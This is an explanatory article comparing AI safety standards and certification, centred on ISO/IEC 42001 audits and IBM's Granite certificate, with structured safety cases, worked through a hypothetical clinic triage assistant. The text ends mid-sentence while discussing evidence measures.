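# AI Safety Standards and Safety Cases: What Each Can and Cannot Establish

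## What are the two approaches, and how do they differ?

Safety assurance means giving other people good reason to believe that a system will not do unacceptable harm. There are two main approaches for AI systems, both used earlier for aircraft and power stations. In the first, conformity to a standard, a recognised body publishes requirements and the developer shows that its product, working methods or whole organisation meets them. In the second, the safety case, the developer argues, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Neither approach proves that a system is safe. They also address different questions, and a good deal of confusion about AI safety comes from treating an answer to one as an answer to the other.

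### Standards, conformity assessment and certification

The entry *standard* (2013) in Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), formally defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics "for common and repeated use". Because a standard is meant for repeated use, the committee that writes it does not have one particular system in mind and cannot know where people will install the systems it covers.

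Conformity assessment means showing that something meets specified requirements. *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary shared by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC, defines the term broadly enough to cover products, processes, systems, people and organisations. The requirements can be detailed or general. The vocabulary also sorts assessments by who carries them out. In a first-party assessment, the provider checks itself. In a second-party assessment, the checker has a user's interest in the result, as a hospital does when it inspects a supplier. In a third-party assessment, the checker is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the result.

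Certification is third-party conformity assessment. ISO's public guide *Conformity assessment* describes it as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO publishes standards but issues no certificates, so a company that advertises itself as "ISO-certified" got its certificate from another body. A certificate gives no contractual or legal guarantee by itself, according to a note on statements of conformity in the ISO/IEC vocabulary, which the European data-infrastructure project Gaia-X reproduces on its page *Attestation*. Any legal effect has to come from a law or contract that refers to the certificate.

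### Safety cases

In its guide for inspectors, *Safety cases* (reissued June 2026), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) defines a safety case as a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that justifies nuclear safety at each stage of an installation's life. The British defence ministry's definition, quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), adds that the case must hold "for a given application in a given operating environment". "Assurance case" is the general term for such an argument about any property, including safety and security.

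A safety case consists of a claim to be shown, the facts that serve as evidence, and an argument from those facts to the claim.

A hypothetical clinic takes messages from patients through its website. An assistant built on a language model reads each message and puts it in one of three queues: emergency, today, or routine. Staff work through the queues in that order. The main hazard (a state of the system that can lead to harm) is an emergency message in one of the lower queues. As safeguards, a nurse skims the lower queues every hour, and the clinic uses its web page to tell patients with certain symptoms to call an ambulance instead of sending a message. A missed emergency is a message that describes an emergency but that nobody at the clinic acts on in time.

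Suppose the developer claims that the assistant puts fewer than one in fifty emergencies in a lower-priority queue, and the evidence is a test on several thousand old messages that nurses had already sorted. Someone working from a checklist could simply file the test report, but the author of a safety case also has to explain why the report is enough to support the claim. The explanation has to include reasons to believe that the nurses sorted the messages correctly, that future messages will resemble these, and that the developer kept the test messages out of the training data.

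The computer scientist John Rushby argues in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015) that the central difference between standards and safety cases is that standards and guidelines generally specify only the evidence developers must produce, not the argument for why that evidence is sufficient. The committee that wrote the standard presumably had such an argument but left it out of the document. His main example is DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, which list 71 objectives for the most critical software. Developers may use another method if they give a rationale for it, but this is hard because DO-178C gives no explicit rationale for its own methods that they could use as a benchmark.

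*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two approaches slightly differently. A safety case must conclude that the system is safe enough, which is a claim about an outcome. It cannot conclude with a claim about the product, such as "the design adheres to safety standards", or about the process, such as "we tested it with the best techniques". The reviewer also assumes the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise.

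### Two distinctions that people run together

It is tempting to say that standards are prescriptive and safety cases are goal-based. This mixes up two separate matters.

Requirements differ in how they are expressed and in what they apply to. A prescriptive rule specifies what the developer must do, while a goal-based rule specifies what the developer must achieve and leaves the developer to show how. Either kind of rule can apply to an organisation, a process or a product, as some made-up requirements for the clinic's assistant show. A management-system standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, covers how an organisation sets policies, assigns duties and treats risks. A process standard covers the steps by which people develop and check a product, and a product standard covers measurable properties of the product itself.

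| Applies to | Prescriptive | Goal-based |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | The developer appoints a safety officer and reviews incidents every quarter. | The developer learns of serious faults soon enough to withdraw the assistant before they hurt anyone. |
| Process | Two clinicians label every test message. | The test labels match what a careful clinician would decide. |
| Product | Any message containing "chest pain" goes to the emergency queue. | The assistant puts fewer than one emergency in fifty in a lower queue. |

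Existing rules fall in different parts of this grid. An old boiler rule that rivet holes must be drilled, never punched, is highly prescriptive. American airworthiness rules set a goal for the product: failures that would prevent safe flight and landing must be so unlikely that none is expected in the whole operational life of all aircraft of a type. DO-178C applies to the process, but its predecessor, DO-178B, already let developers decide how to build and check their software as long as they met the objectives. A standard therefore need not be prescriptive. Goal-based rules create a demand for safety cases, since somebody has to show that the developer reached the goal.

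The grid also shows that certificates vary widely in how useful they are to a patient. A certificate for the bottom right-hand cell would come fairly close to establishing what the clinic wants to know, while one for the top left-hand cell would establish much less.

### A short history

Rushby traces the standards approach to steam boiler explosions. In the 1830s the United States government helped to pay for research into their causes, and the Steamboat Act of 1852 then required pressure tests and safety valves. Engineering societies wrote codes based on the growing knowledge of boiler safety, and American states began to make those codes law from 1907. In Britain, boiler explosions killed 636 people in the decade from 1866 and 185 in the decade from 1886, although typical working pressures had more than doubled by the end of the century. Civil aviation followed the same model. A federal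 act of 1926 made the US Secretary of Commerce responsible for certifying aircraft, and the industry's software guidelines followed in 1982, with revisions up to DO-178C in 2011.

Safety cases came out of British nuclear power. The 1957 Windscale fire, in a reactor that made plutonium, led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and to a nuclear inspectorate, as Nuclear Engineering International recounts in *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. Rushby dates the industry's use of safety cases to the years after the fire, and Feakins and colleagues put their formal introduction in 1965, when the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* consolidated earlier legislation. Today, ONR explains, a condition of operators' licences under the Act requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. The idea gained wider support in 1972, when a government committee under Lord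 Robens argued that those who create risks should control them and that regulations should set goals. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people, Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended safety cases for the offshore industry. Within a decade of their adoption, reportable accidents there had fallen by more than 75 per cent. This is not decisive evidence for safety cases, because boiler deaths fell by about 71 per cent under inspection and codes, and both are before-and-after figures from periods in which much else changed. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who are researchers in the field, found little empirical evidence of what safety cases deliver, though they add that most other safety activities lack such evidence too.

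Early nuclear safety cases described a design in narrative form. In the late 1970s, British engineers had to justify a reactor with a computer-based shutdown system. They had no good way to fit computers into the narrative, so they began to set out the safety argument explicitly. Safety cases have since spread to defence, railways and medical devices, and in October 2023 to high-rise housing in the UK. An article summary from AmSECT, an American medical society, links the housing change to the Grenfell Tower fire. Safety cases reached frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, in 2024. Buhl and colleagues published their proposal that year, the UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research agenda, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have brought them into their safety policies. Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older tradition, complain that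 much of this work uses the name but argues only about the moment of release, whereas a nuclear or defence safety case runs from early design to decommissioning.

### The certificate and the case, side by side

Back to the clinic. Suppose the developer holds a certificate against a management-system standard, and suppose that somebody has also written a sound safety case for the assistant. The certificate would support this sentence:

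> The developer's management system meets standard X.

The safety case would support this one:

> In this clinic, with these safeguards, the risk of a missed emergency is below Y.

Y is the acceptance criterion, the level of risk that counts as safe enough, and it must be set before anyone judges the evidence. The number could be very different for a frontier model. Purely as an illustration, Buhl and colleagues treat a risk as unacceptable if the yearly probability of an event that kills 1,000 or more people is one in ten million or higher.

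The certificate does not establish the safety case's claim, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the clinic receives 200 messages a day, two of them emergencies, and the assistant puts one emergency in fifty in a lower queue. That makes about 15 misplaced emergencies a year. If the nurse's hourly check catches nine in ten of those, one or two a year are missed. If the clinic then drops the check because it is short of staff, the risk rises tenfold, but the certificate is still as valid as before because nothing has changed at the developer. An auditor could review the developer's policies, risk register and minutes flawlessly without learning anything about the nurse's check.

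Failing an audit also doesn't show that the risk is above Y. Two doctors might build the assistant over a few weekends, with no written policies or risk register, and an auditor would be right to refuse them a certificate. But their clinic is tiny, and a nurse reads every message within ten minutes, whichever queue it lands in, so the risk may well be below Y. The safety case, however, gives no assurance about next year. If the doctors switch to a new model, the old case no longer holds and they have to make a new one, whereas a working management system gives at least some reason to expect that its owner will check the new model before patients use it.

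The same gap exists among frontier developers, although no certificates are involved. Many have published safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies for measuring dangerous capabilities and responding to them. Buhl and colleagues point out that showing a company followed its framework is not enough to make a safety case. The developer must also justify the framework and explain why a model that stays under the framework's thresholds is safe enough to release.

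### Why the choice matters for AI

Engineers check conventional software against written requirements. Under DO-178C, they check that the software's high-level requirements capture everything in the system requirements and add nothing extraneous, then trace those requirements down to code and tests. This supports the claim that the program does what the requirements state, but not that the system requirements themselves are right. Rushby reported in 2015 that nobody had traced a serious airliner incident to faulty software. Investigators had traced some to faulty requirements, which are outside the scope of DO-178C.

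The clinic's assistant has no such document. The model learned to sort messages by urgency from data, not from rules its developer wrote, so no line of code corresponds to "chest pain goes first". The developer could write that rule down and test for it. But patients also write "my arm feels heavy and I can't stop sweating", or "it's the same as before I went into hospital last time", and no one can list in advance every sentence that ought to alarm a nurse. The developer can specify parts of the task and test the rest on a sample of messages.

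This makes both approaches harder to apply, in different ways. A standards committee finds it hard to write requirements for the product because it cannot fully specify correct behaviour. It can more easily agree on requirements for the organisation and the process, but these bear least directly on what happens to the patient. Standards also codify experience with earlier systems, as Rushby stresses, and there is little experience with language models. Someone writing a safety case can choose evidence that suits a new kind of system, but still has to argue from the test messages to messages nobody has seen. Feakins and colleagues expect many of the quantitative methods used in older industries to be hard to apply here, including formal (mathematical) verification of large neural networks. They also note that frontier AI lacks the established regulations and standards from which engineers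 in other fields derive their safety requirements.

This freedom comes with less scrutiny. A whole industry reviews a standard before it is published and keeps finding faults in it for years, but perhaps only the developers and one regulator will ever read a safety case written for a single system. Rushby, who favours safety cases on the whole, names this as his largest concern about them.

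## What does a certificate against an AI standard attest?

In the clinic example, the developer held a certificate against "standard X". For a real AI company, X would probably be ISO/IEC 42001, published on 18 December 2023 (IEC, 2023). ISO describes it as the first international standard for AI management systems. A certificate attests that the company's management system, meaning its policies, objectives and processes for AI, meets this standard. The certificate's value to a buyer depends on what the standard requires and how closely the auditors looked.

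### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. ISO (2023) gave them the same numbers, titles and core wording as the clauses of its other management-system standards, so that a company can add AI to the system it already runs for quality or information security. The clinic's developer would have to do roughly this:

| Clause | Subject | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
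| 4 | Context | Decides which teams and products the system covers, and whose needs matter (patients, clinics, regulators). |
| 5 | Leadership | Adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities. |
| 6 | Planning | Assesses risks, such as an emergency in the wrong queue, and chooses controls. Plans how to assess the effects on patients. |
| 7 | Support | Provides money and competent staff, and keeps documents in order. |
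| 8 | Operation | Carries out the assessments and puts the controls in place. |
| 9 | Performance evaluation | Monitors results, audits itself and has managers review the findings. |
| 10 | Improvement | Corrects failures and deals with their causes. |

No clause specifies how well the assistant has to sort messages. Under clause 6, the organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. One developer might tolerate one misplaced emergency in fifty and another might tolerate one in ten, and both could conform if they documented their criteria and acted on them. ISO writes in the introduction that the document "avoids specific guidance on management processes" and leaves organisations to draw on other standards and their own experience. Danish Standards, Denmark's national standards body, likewise describes the standard on its page *ISO/IEC 42001* as a way to manage AI risks across an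 organisation, without going into particular applications.

Much of the material specific to AI is in Annex A, a four-page list of 38 controls (measures for dealing with risk). They cover policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the life cycle of AI systems, data, information for users and others, responsible use, and relations with suppliers and customers. One control requires the organisation to define and document how it will verify and validate an AI system. The clinic's developer would therefore need a documented test, but would itself choose the test and decide what counted as passing. Annex B adds about 25 pages of guidance on putting the controls into practice.

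An organisation does not have to use every control in Annex A, and it can add its own. It compares the controls it has chosen with the annex to check that it has not missed any necessary ones. It then writes a Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls that apply and gives the reasons for including or excluding each one. For example, a firm that builds products on another company's model might argue that the controls on acquiring training data do not apply to it. Two firms with the same certificate may therefore have quite different controls, and a buyer needs their Statements of Applicability to see the difference.

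The meaning of "organisation" can also vary. If the certified unit belongs to a larger company, the term refers only to the part within the scope of the management system. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* calls the concept of organisation quite flexible when it addresses whether a single department can seek certification. The standard is also open to organisations that only use AI, so the clinic could have its own management system, with the nurse's hourly check among its controls. An auditor there would then have reason to ask for a record of those checks.

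### Who checks the company, and who checks the certifier

The certifiers are largely private organisations, according to ISO's *How to become a certification body*, and take responsibility for the certificates they issue. A company chooses its certifier and pays for the audit, so the certifier has a commercial reason to keep the company happy.

Accreditation is meant to counter this. An accreditation body, usually a national one, checks that the certifier follows international rules, chiefly ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that audit management systems. An international association, Global Accreditation Cooperation, sits above the accreditation bodies. According to ISO, it has taken over the roles of the International Accreditation Forum and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation. ISO also says that mutual recognition agreements, by which countries formally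 accept each other's accreditations and certificates, increase confidence across borders.

A certifier's accreditation may not cover every service it offers. IAS (2026), an American accreditation body, accredits G-CERTI, a certifier in Seoul, only for the services listed in the scope of accreditation, on a four-year cycle with periodic assessments. A buyer who receives an AI certificate from an accredited certifier should therefore check that the accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001. Accreditation is voluntary, and ISO cautions that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable. But the buyer then lacks independent confirmation that the certifier is competent.

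For the first year and a half after ISO/IEC 42001 appeared, certifiers had no published international standard specifically for auditing AI management systems. ISO (2025) published the first, ISO/IEC 42006, in July 2025. It adds requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1 without replacing it. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025), the British edition, explains that a new certification market needs specific competence criteria for certifiers' staff. Accreditation bodies can assess certifiers against the standard, but its publication alone does not oblige them to.

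Under the final draft, which ISO prepared in January 2025, a certifier may not advise its certification clients on AI management or risk management, or carry out their internal audits, even if it calls them "inspections". An audit team must collectively know the client's branch of AI and its area of use, which for the clinic's assistant would mean language processing and healthcare. The length of an audit is first set by the number of people involved in the AI life cycle and then adjusted for other factors, so a small team with a powerful model would start from a short audit.

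The same draft requires certifiers to have insurance or an equivalent. According to a note, this covers damage that arises when an organisation breaches its duties under ISO/IEC 42001 and "is not product liability", so a certifier working on these terms does not vouch for the product.

### What the auditors see

A first audit under ISO/IEC 17021-1 has two stages. In the first, auditors review the company's documents and judge whether it is ready for the second, in which they check whether people work as the documents describe. They interview staff and look at records, but they cannot look at every record.

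Suppose the clinic's developer changed its assistant 200 times last year and skipped the required risk assessment for ten of those changes. An auditor who checks 15 of the 200 files at random has about a 45 per cent chance of missing all ten. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, she would need to check 51. Real auditors don't choose purely at random. They do better than these figures if they ask about changes likely to have skipped the assessment, such as one made in a hurry on a Friday evening, and worse if they let the company pick the files.

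When auditors find that the company has failed to meet a requirement, they record a nonconformity. ISO/IEC 17021-1 distinguishes major nonconformities, which affect the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, from minor ones, which do not. Before issuing a certificate, the certifier must verify that the company has corrected any major nonconformities and accept its plan for correcting any minor ones. A company can therefore receive a certificate before it has corrected known minor nonconformities. A finding of "no nonconformities" means only that the auditors found none in what they examined.

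After certification, the auditors return at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which is usually shorter than the initial audit and covers only part of the system. A full recertification audit follows in the third year. Between audits, the certifier relies largely on the company to report significant changes.

### A certificate read closely

On 14 April 2026, CIS (2026), a certification body in Vienna, issued an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to Graphwise, a software group made up of Semantic Web Company in Vienna and Ontotext in Sofia. CIS confirms in the certificate that it audited the organisation and that the organisation's AI management system meets the standard. The certificate lists two addresses in Vienna and one in Sofia, but does not name any AI system or include test results.

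The scope covers the development, deployment and ongoing management of AI systems. It excludes systems in early research and development that customers do not yet use. The exclusion is sensible, since few firms could put every experiment through a full set of procedures. But developers make many important choices early, such as which data to train on, and the auditors did not need to examine how Graphwise makes them. A system comes within the scope once customers start to use it, and a careful buyer would ask whether the company then reviews its early decisions.

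The certificate also refers to version 1.1 of Graphwise's Statement of Applicability, a spreadsheet dated 15 October 2025. The buyer should ask for that version, because they cannot tell from the certificate alone which of the 38 controls Graphwise applies.

The certificate runs until 13 April 2029, with annual surveillance audits. Certifiers can suspend certificates, withdraw them or reduce their scope. CIS documents current validity only on its website, so a copy of the certificate proves only that the company held it on the day of issue. Similarly, an information-security certificate that Bureau Veritas (2026) issued for IBM's cloud infrastructure expires in October 2029, "subject to the continued satisfactory operation" of the management system.

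Buyers can look up a certificate in CertSearch, an international database, or check with the certifier, according to ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification*. CertSearch lists only accredited certificates, so a missing entry does not prove that a certificate is false. Some certifiers also run their own directories, such as Schellman's *ISO Certificate Directory*, which is searchable by company name.

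### IBM's certificate for Granite

Granite is IBM's family of open language models. In autumn 2025 IBM announced that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for "the AI Management System (AIMS) of IBM Granite". Two IBM employees, Gauthier and Leist, give the details in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*. The auditor was Schellman, an American certifier that the accreditation body ANAB had recognised in 2024, before ISO/IEC 42006 existed. The process took less than three months, and Schellman recorded no nonconformities.

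When IBM released its next generation of models that autumn, it described the models as certified, rather than the management system as it had before. Soule and Bergmann, in *IBM Granite 4.0*, called them "the world's first open models to receive ISO 42001 certification" and said organisations could build on the models with confidence even in high-stakes settings. They also wrote that Granite had received "accreditation", which is the term for recognising certifiers and laboratories. In the trade press, TechRepublic's *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI* repeated the claim that the models were "ISO 42001 certified".

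A model cannot conform to ISO/IEC 42001, because its requirements apply to organisations. According to the introduction to ISO/IEC 42006, a certifier can include a management-system certificate in a wider scheme for certifying products under ISO/IEC 17065, and a further standard applies to any mark of conformity on an AI product. Including the certificate can avoid some duplicate checks, but the product scheme must still set requirements for the product itself.

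Suppose a hospital wants to use IBM's Granite models to summarise patients' notes. It can infer from the certificate that IBM has assigned responsibility for the models, assesses their risks and effects by a set procedure, and keeps records, and that an outside auditor found no breach of the standard in what it examined. The hospital can also expect IBM to have a way to handle faults it reports.

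The certificate supports very few conclusions about the models' behaviour. It includes no figure for how often Granite leaves out an allergy or invents a diagnosis, and no comparison with other models. IBM had also announced more Granite models for later in 2025. If IBM develops them under the same management system, the certificate covers their development too, but the audit cannot have established how models that were unfinished or did not yet exist would behave. The certificate also provides no evidence on whether well-managed developers tend to make safer models.

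IBM does have more direct evidence of how its models behave. Gauthier and Leist mention stress tests against real-world threats and open benchmarks for safety and bias, which they say go "beyond certification requirements". Soule and Bergmann also mention a programme that pays outside researchers up to $100,000 for finding flaws. The hospital would learn more from the results of this work, and more still from a trial on its own notes. IBM also signs its model files cryptographically, which lets users check that a file came from IBM and that nobody has altered it, but a signature is not evidence of how the model behaves.

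### What a buyer does get

A certificate gives a buyer more than the company's word. Suppose the clinic misses an emergency after the developer updates the assistant. A developer with a working management system should be able to identify who approved the update, produce the risk assessment and test record, and show how it addressed the cause. The two doctors who built their assistant over a few weekends might have to rely on memory.

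Earning a certificate can take a young AI company considerable work. AIQI notes that organisations without an earlier certificate for quality or information security may lack regular reviews, involvement by senior managers and a formal way of handling risk. They have to build these before they can pass. Outside auditors then check every year whether the procedures are still in use, which is more scrutiny than most internal policies get.

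Certificates also make suppliers easier to compare, because every applicant must meet the same clauses. A hospital can ask two suppliers for their latest internal audit and expect both to know what that means. But it also has to compare the certificates' scopes. The scope published by ServiceNow, a business-software company, covers only the management system that supports its AI products, in the company's roles as "AI producer and AI provider". It does not extend to how customers use those products. Similarly, IBM's cloud certificate does not cover Granite, which is also an IBM product.

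### Other AI standards, by what they govern

Most AI standards and frameworks do not lead to a certificate. Some set no requirements that an auditor could check, and others define a measurement but not the result needed to pass.

| Governs | Example | Can a certifier use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | ISO/IEC 42001, AI management systems | Yes |
| Organisation | AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | No, guidance only |
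| Process | ISO/IEC 23894, AI risk management | No, guidance only |
| Process | ISO/IEC 42005, assessing an AI system's impact on people and society | No, guidance only |
| Process | ISO/IEC 5338, life-cycle processes for AI systems | Mainly a reference for developers |
| Product | ISO/IEC 25059, quality characteristics of AI systems | Only with added pass marks |
| Product | IEEE 7001, transparency of autonomous systems | An assessor can check its defined levels |
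| Test method | ISO/IEC TS 4213, performance of machine-learning classifiers | A laboratory can test and report by it |
| Test method | ISO/IEC 24029-2, robustness of neural networks by formal methods | A laboratory can test and report by it |
| Vocabulary | ISO/IEC 22989, AI concepts and terms | No, nothing to certify |
| Vocabulary | ISO/IEC 23053, a common description of machine-learning systems | No, nothing to certify |

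ISO/IEC 42001 is the only document in the table with an established certification market, and its requirements apply to the organisation. The Slovenian standards body published it as a European standard in May 2026 (SIST, 2026), but that alone does not make it a harmonised standard with legal effect under European law.

The documents that most directly address a system's behaviour set no acceptable level of error. The clinic's assistant classifies each message into one of three queues, so its developer could measure and report its errors using the methods in ISO/IEC TS 4213. A patient's relative would learn more from that report than from the management-system certificate, but someone at the clinic would still have to decide whether the error rate was low enough.

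Guidance documents can shape a company's work without leading to a certificate. *A guide to the ISO/IEC 42000 series*, from the certification company SGS, describes how firms can fit the guidance on impact assessment into their risk management and management system. NIST's framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary and groups its advice under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST does not certify anyone against it. When a company advertises that its practices "align with" the framework, it is usually making a first-party statement. A consultant may have checked the claim, but the company chose which parts of the advice to follow, and the framework has no fixed list of requirements that the company could have failed to meet.

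## How does a safety case get from evidence to a claim of safety?

A safety case starts with the claim that the system is safe enough and breaks it into smaller claims, until each is narrow enough for a test, a log or an inspection to support it directly. At every level, it also needs an argument that the claims or evidence below are enough to justify the claim above. Reviewers can then check the case one step at a time, which they need to do because, as Rushby notes, most safety cases are too large for anyone to grasp whole.

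### From the top claim down

A safety case needs a top claim that could turn out to be false, such as "the clinic will miss fewer than two emergencies a year". "The assistant is safe" is a poor top claim because nobody could say what evidence would count against it.

The claim holds only in a stated operating context. For the clinic, that context might be version 3 of the assistant, about 200 messages a day in English from adult patients, and a nurse on duty whenever the web page accepts messages. A clinic that treats children would need its own safety case, though it could reuse much of this one.

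The limit of two a year is the acceptance criterion. Suppose the doctors chose it because the clinic missed about four a year when receptionists sorted the messages by hand. If they had waited for the test results, they might have picked a number the assistant already met.

The team then looks for hazards. One way is to follow a message from the patient's keyboard to the person who acts on it and ask what could go wrong at each stage. The assistant could put an emergency in a lower-priority queue, an emergency could wait behind a dozen false alarms in the emergency queue, or a message could fail to send while the patient believes it arrived.

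The author can now divide the top claim into sub-claims. Authors often divide by hazard, but they can also divide by component, by operating mode or by stage of the system's life. But some divisions don't work. Rushby points out that showing an aeroplane's wheels, rudder and wings are each safe doesn't show that the aeroplane is safe, because some dangers come from how the parts work together.

Each sub-claim needs evidence. The author also lists the assumptions, which are statements the argument relies on but does not try to show. The clinic's safety case, for example, assumes that patients send about two emergency messages a day. If a flu epidemic doubles that number, the staff can see which part of the argument to recheck.

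### A small safety case for the clinic

The evidence in this example is invented, and a real safety case would divide each sub-claim several more times. Each sub-claim has one defeater (a specific reason to doubt it) and evidence that would answer that doubt.

- Top claim: in this clinic, with these safeguards, the expected number of missed emergencies is below two a year.
  - Hazards found: the team has found every way in which the clinic could miss an emergency, and has eliminated all of them except an emergency in a lower queue.
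    - Evidence: the minutes of a workshop with two nurses, a doctor and a developer; test records for an alarm on unopened emergency messages and for a warning, with a phone number, when a message fails to send.
    - Defeater: the workshop may have overlooked something, such as patients who send a photograph and no text.
    - Answer: a review of every emergency that the clinic treated late in the past three years, in which each one matches a hazard on the team's list.
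  - Error rate low enough: the assistant puts fewer than one emergency in fifty in a lower queue.
    - Evidence: a test on 1,000 old emergency messages from several clinics, of which the assistant misplaced 11.
    - Defeater: the developer may have trained the assistant on some of those messages.
    - Answer: a similar result on messages that patients wrote after the training had finished.
  - Human check works: the nurse finds at least nine in ten of the misplaced emergencies in time.
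    - Evidence: a trial in which the clinic hid 200 old emergency messages in the lower queues over three months, and nurses found 189 of them within the hour.
    - Defeater: nurses may skip the check when the clinic is busy.
    - Answer: six months of logs in which a nurse went through the lower queues every hour, including on short-staffed days.
  - Changes detected: the clinic learns of any change that could make the other sub-claims false, and responds before the risk exceeds the limit.
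    - Evidence: a rule that the developer repeats the test for every new version; the record of a drill in which the developer secretly installed a weaker model and staff noticed the same day.
    - Defeater: the company that supplies the underlying language model could alter it without telling the developer.
    - Answer: a daily test on the same 100 messages, with a record of how it picked up earlier changes to the model.

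The sub-claims combine by the same arithmetic as before. The clinic misses at most about 1.5 of the roughly 15 misplaced emergencies a year, which is under the limit. A reviewer who rejects any of the four sub-claims has to reject the conclusion too, at least until the author repairs the argument.

### Two notations and their common root

An indented list becomes hard to follow once a safety case has hundreds of claims, so authors usually draw a diagram. Two notations are widely used. Adelard, a British consultancy, developed Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE). Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) came out of the University of York in the 1990s, mainly from Tim Kelly's doctoral thesis, and a volunteer group now maintains it. The current rules are in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network.

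Both notations draw on the work of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who in the 1950s tried to describe how people argue outside mathematics. One of his examples is roughly that Peterson is a Swede and almost no Swedes are Roman Catholics, so Peterson is almost certainly not a Roman Catholic. Toulmin called the fact about Peterson the grounds, and the general statement about Swedes the warrant, which entitles the speaker to move from the grounds to the claim. He added a qualifier ("almost certainly"), backing for the warrant, and a rebuttal, meaning the circumstances in which the argument would fail.

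| Part of the argument | CAE | GSN | Toulmin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The statement to be shown | Claim | Goal | Claim |
| The reasoning that connects the support to it | Argument | Strategy | Warrant |
| The facts at the bottom | Evidence | Solution | Grounds |

The two notations look much alike, apart from the shapes of the boxes and the direction of the arrows, but CAE encourages authors to put more effort into justifying each step, sometimes at length, while a GSN diagram conveys the overall structure better. GSN lets an author connect a goal directly to its sub-goals without stating the strategy. Rushby objects that readers may then supply different reasons for the unexplained step.

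A safety case can depend heavily on a single assumption, as in an example from the GSN standard that Rushby reproduces. The top goal is that a control system is acceptably safe to operate. Below it are three hazards. The developers have eliminated one, and the other two must each stay below a yearly probability. An oval beside them contains the assumption "All hazards have been identified". If that is false, the work on the three hazards may not matter much. The clinic's safety case therefore treats this assumption as a sub-claim, which needs evidence.

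Rushby thinks Toulmin's influence on the field is unfortunate. Toulmin had in mind subjects such as ethics, where people may disagree even about basic premises, and he gave up the strict separation between the facts of an argument and the logic that connects them. Rushby argues that engineers should not loosen the logic just because they are often unsure about the facts. He adds that the notations dropped the qualifier, one of Toulmin's more useful ideas, so a reader often cannot tell whether the author means that the argument proves the claim or only makes it likely.

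### True evidence, false conclusion

The clinic could still miss seven emergencies a year even if all its evidence is accurate. That evidence is that the assistant misplaced 11 of 1,000 test messages and the nurses found 189 of the 200 hidden ones.

The trial's weakness would be its choice of hidden messages. The clinic took them from old emergencies in general, and most were easy to recognise, with phrases like "crushing pain in my chest". The emergencies that the assistant misplaces are harder to recognise. A tired nurse can miss "It's the same as before I went into hospital last time" for the same reason that the software missed it. If she finds only half of these, about seven of the 15 misplaced emergencies a year go unnoticed. The clinic can measure how many she finds by repeating the trial with messages that the assistant has actually misplaced.

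A safety case as a whole is always an inductive argument. Its premises may strongly support the conclusion, but they do not guarantee it the way true premises do in a deductive argument, such as a mathematical proof. This is because the author has to reason from tests already done to messages nobody has written yet, and from the hazards people thought of to all the hazards there are.

Rushby would nevertheless make every step from sub-claims to a higher claim deductive and leave the uncertainty in the steps from evidence to sub-claims. The clinic's arithmetic works this way. If the sub-claims and the assumption of two emergencies a day are true, the top claim must be true. The doubt about odd messages is about whether the trial supports the sub-claim about the nurse. A vaguer sub-claim, such as "nurses are good at spotting emergencies", would have moved that doubt into the step from the sub-claims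 to the top claim, where a reviewer might easily miss it.

He justifies this rule by arguing that nobody can measure the gap in an inductive step. Some missing premise would close the gap. If the author knows what it is, they should add it to the argument. Otherwise, they can't judge how much it matters.

Philosophers of science object that the conditions on a general claim can never be fully listed. A metal bar lengthens in proportion to its temperature, but only if nothing rigid encases it, nobody is hammering one end flat, and so on. A safety argument also depends on conditions that its author hasn't thought of, so it seems more honest to call every step inductive. Rushby concedes that his position is philosophically "hubris" but defends it on practical grounds, because an author who commits to a definite list of conditions gives reviewers something to attack. This seems right as far as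 it goes, but the rule only moves the doubt elsewhere. For a system that learned its task from data, much of the uncertainty is in the evidence, and tidier reasoning from that evidence does nothing to reduce it.

### Searching for defeaters

People who build a safety case want it to succeed, and confirmation bias tends to make them notice the facts that support it. Deliberately searching for defeaters, much as engineers search for hazards in the system itself, is meant to counter this bias.

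Defeaters come in two kinds. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence does not establish the claim, though the claim may still be true. An example is that the developer trained the assistant on the test messages. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the claim is false, such as a month of records in which the assistant misplaced one emergency in ten. Version 3 of the GSN standard added symbols for such challenges, according to SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021). Users can attach a "counter goal" to any part of the diagram and mark that part as defeated if the challenge succeeds.

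*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) centres its method on the search for defeaters, which are doubts about the safety case. A finished case should be indefeasible, meaning that its writers have dealt with every doubt they identified and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. They can deal with a defeater by showing that it is mistaken or by changing the system or the argument. Some doubts will still remain, and the writers must record them, examine them and consciously decide to accept them.

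The method also has a stricter rule for evidence, which must favour the claim over its opposite. One of several measures that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss, named after the philosophers Kemeny and Oppenheim, compares how likely the evidence *e* would be if the claim *c* were true with how likely it would be if *c* were false:

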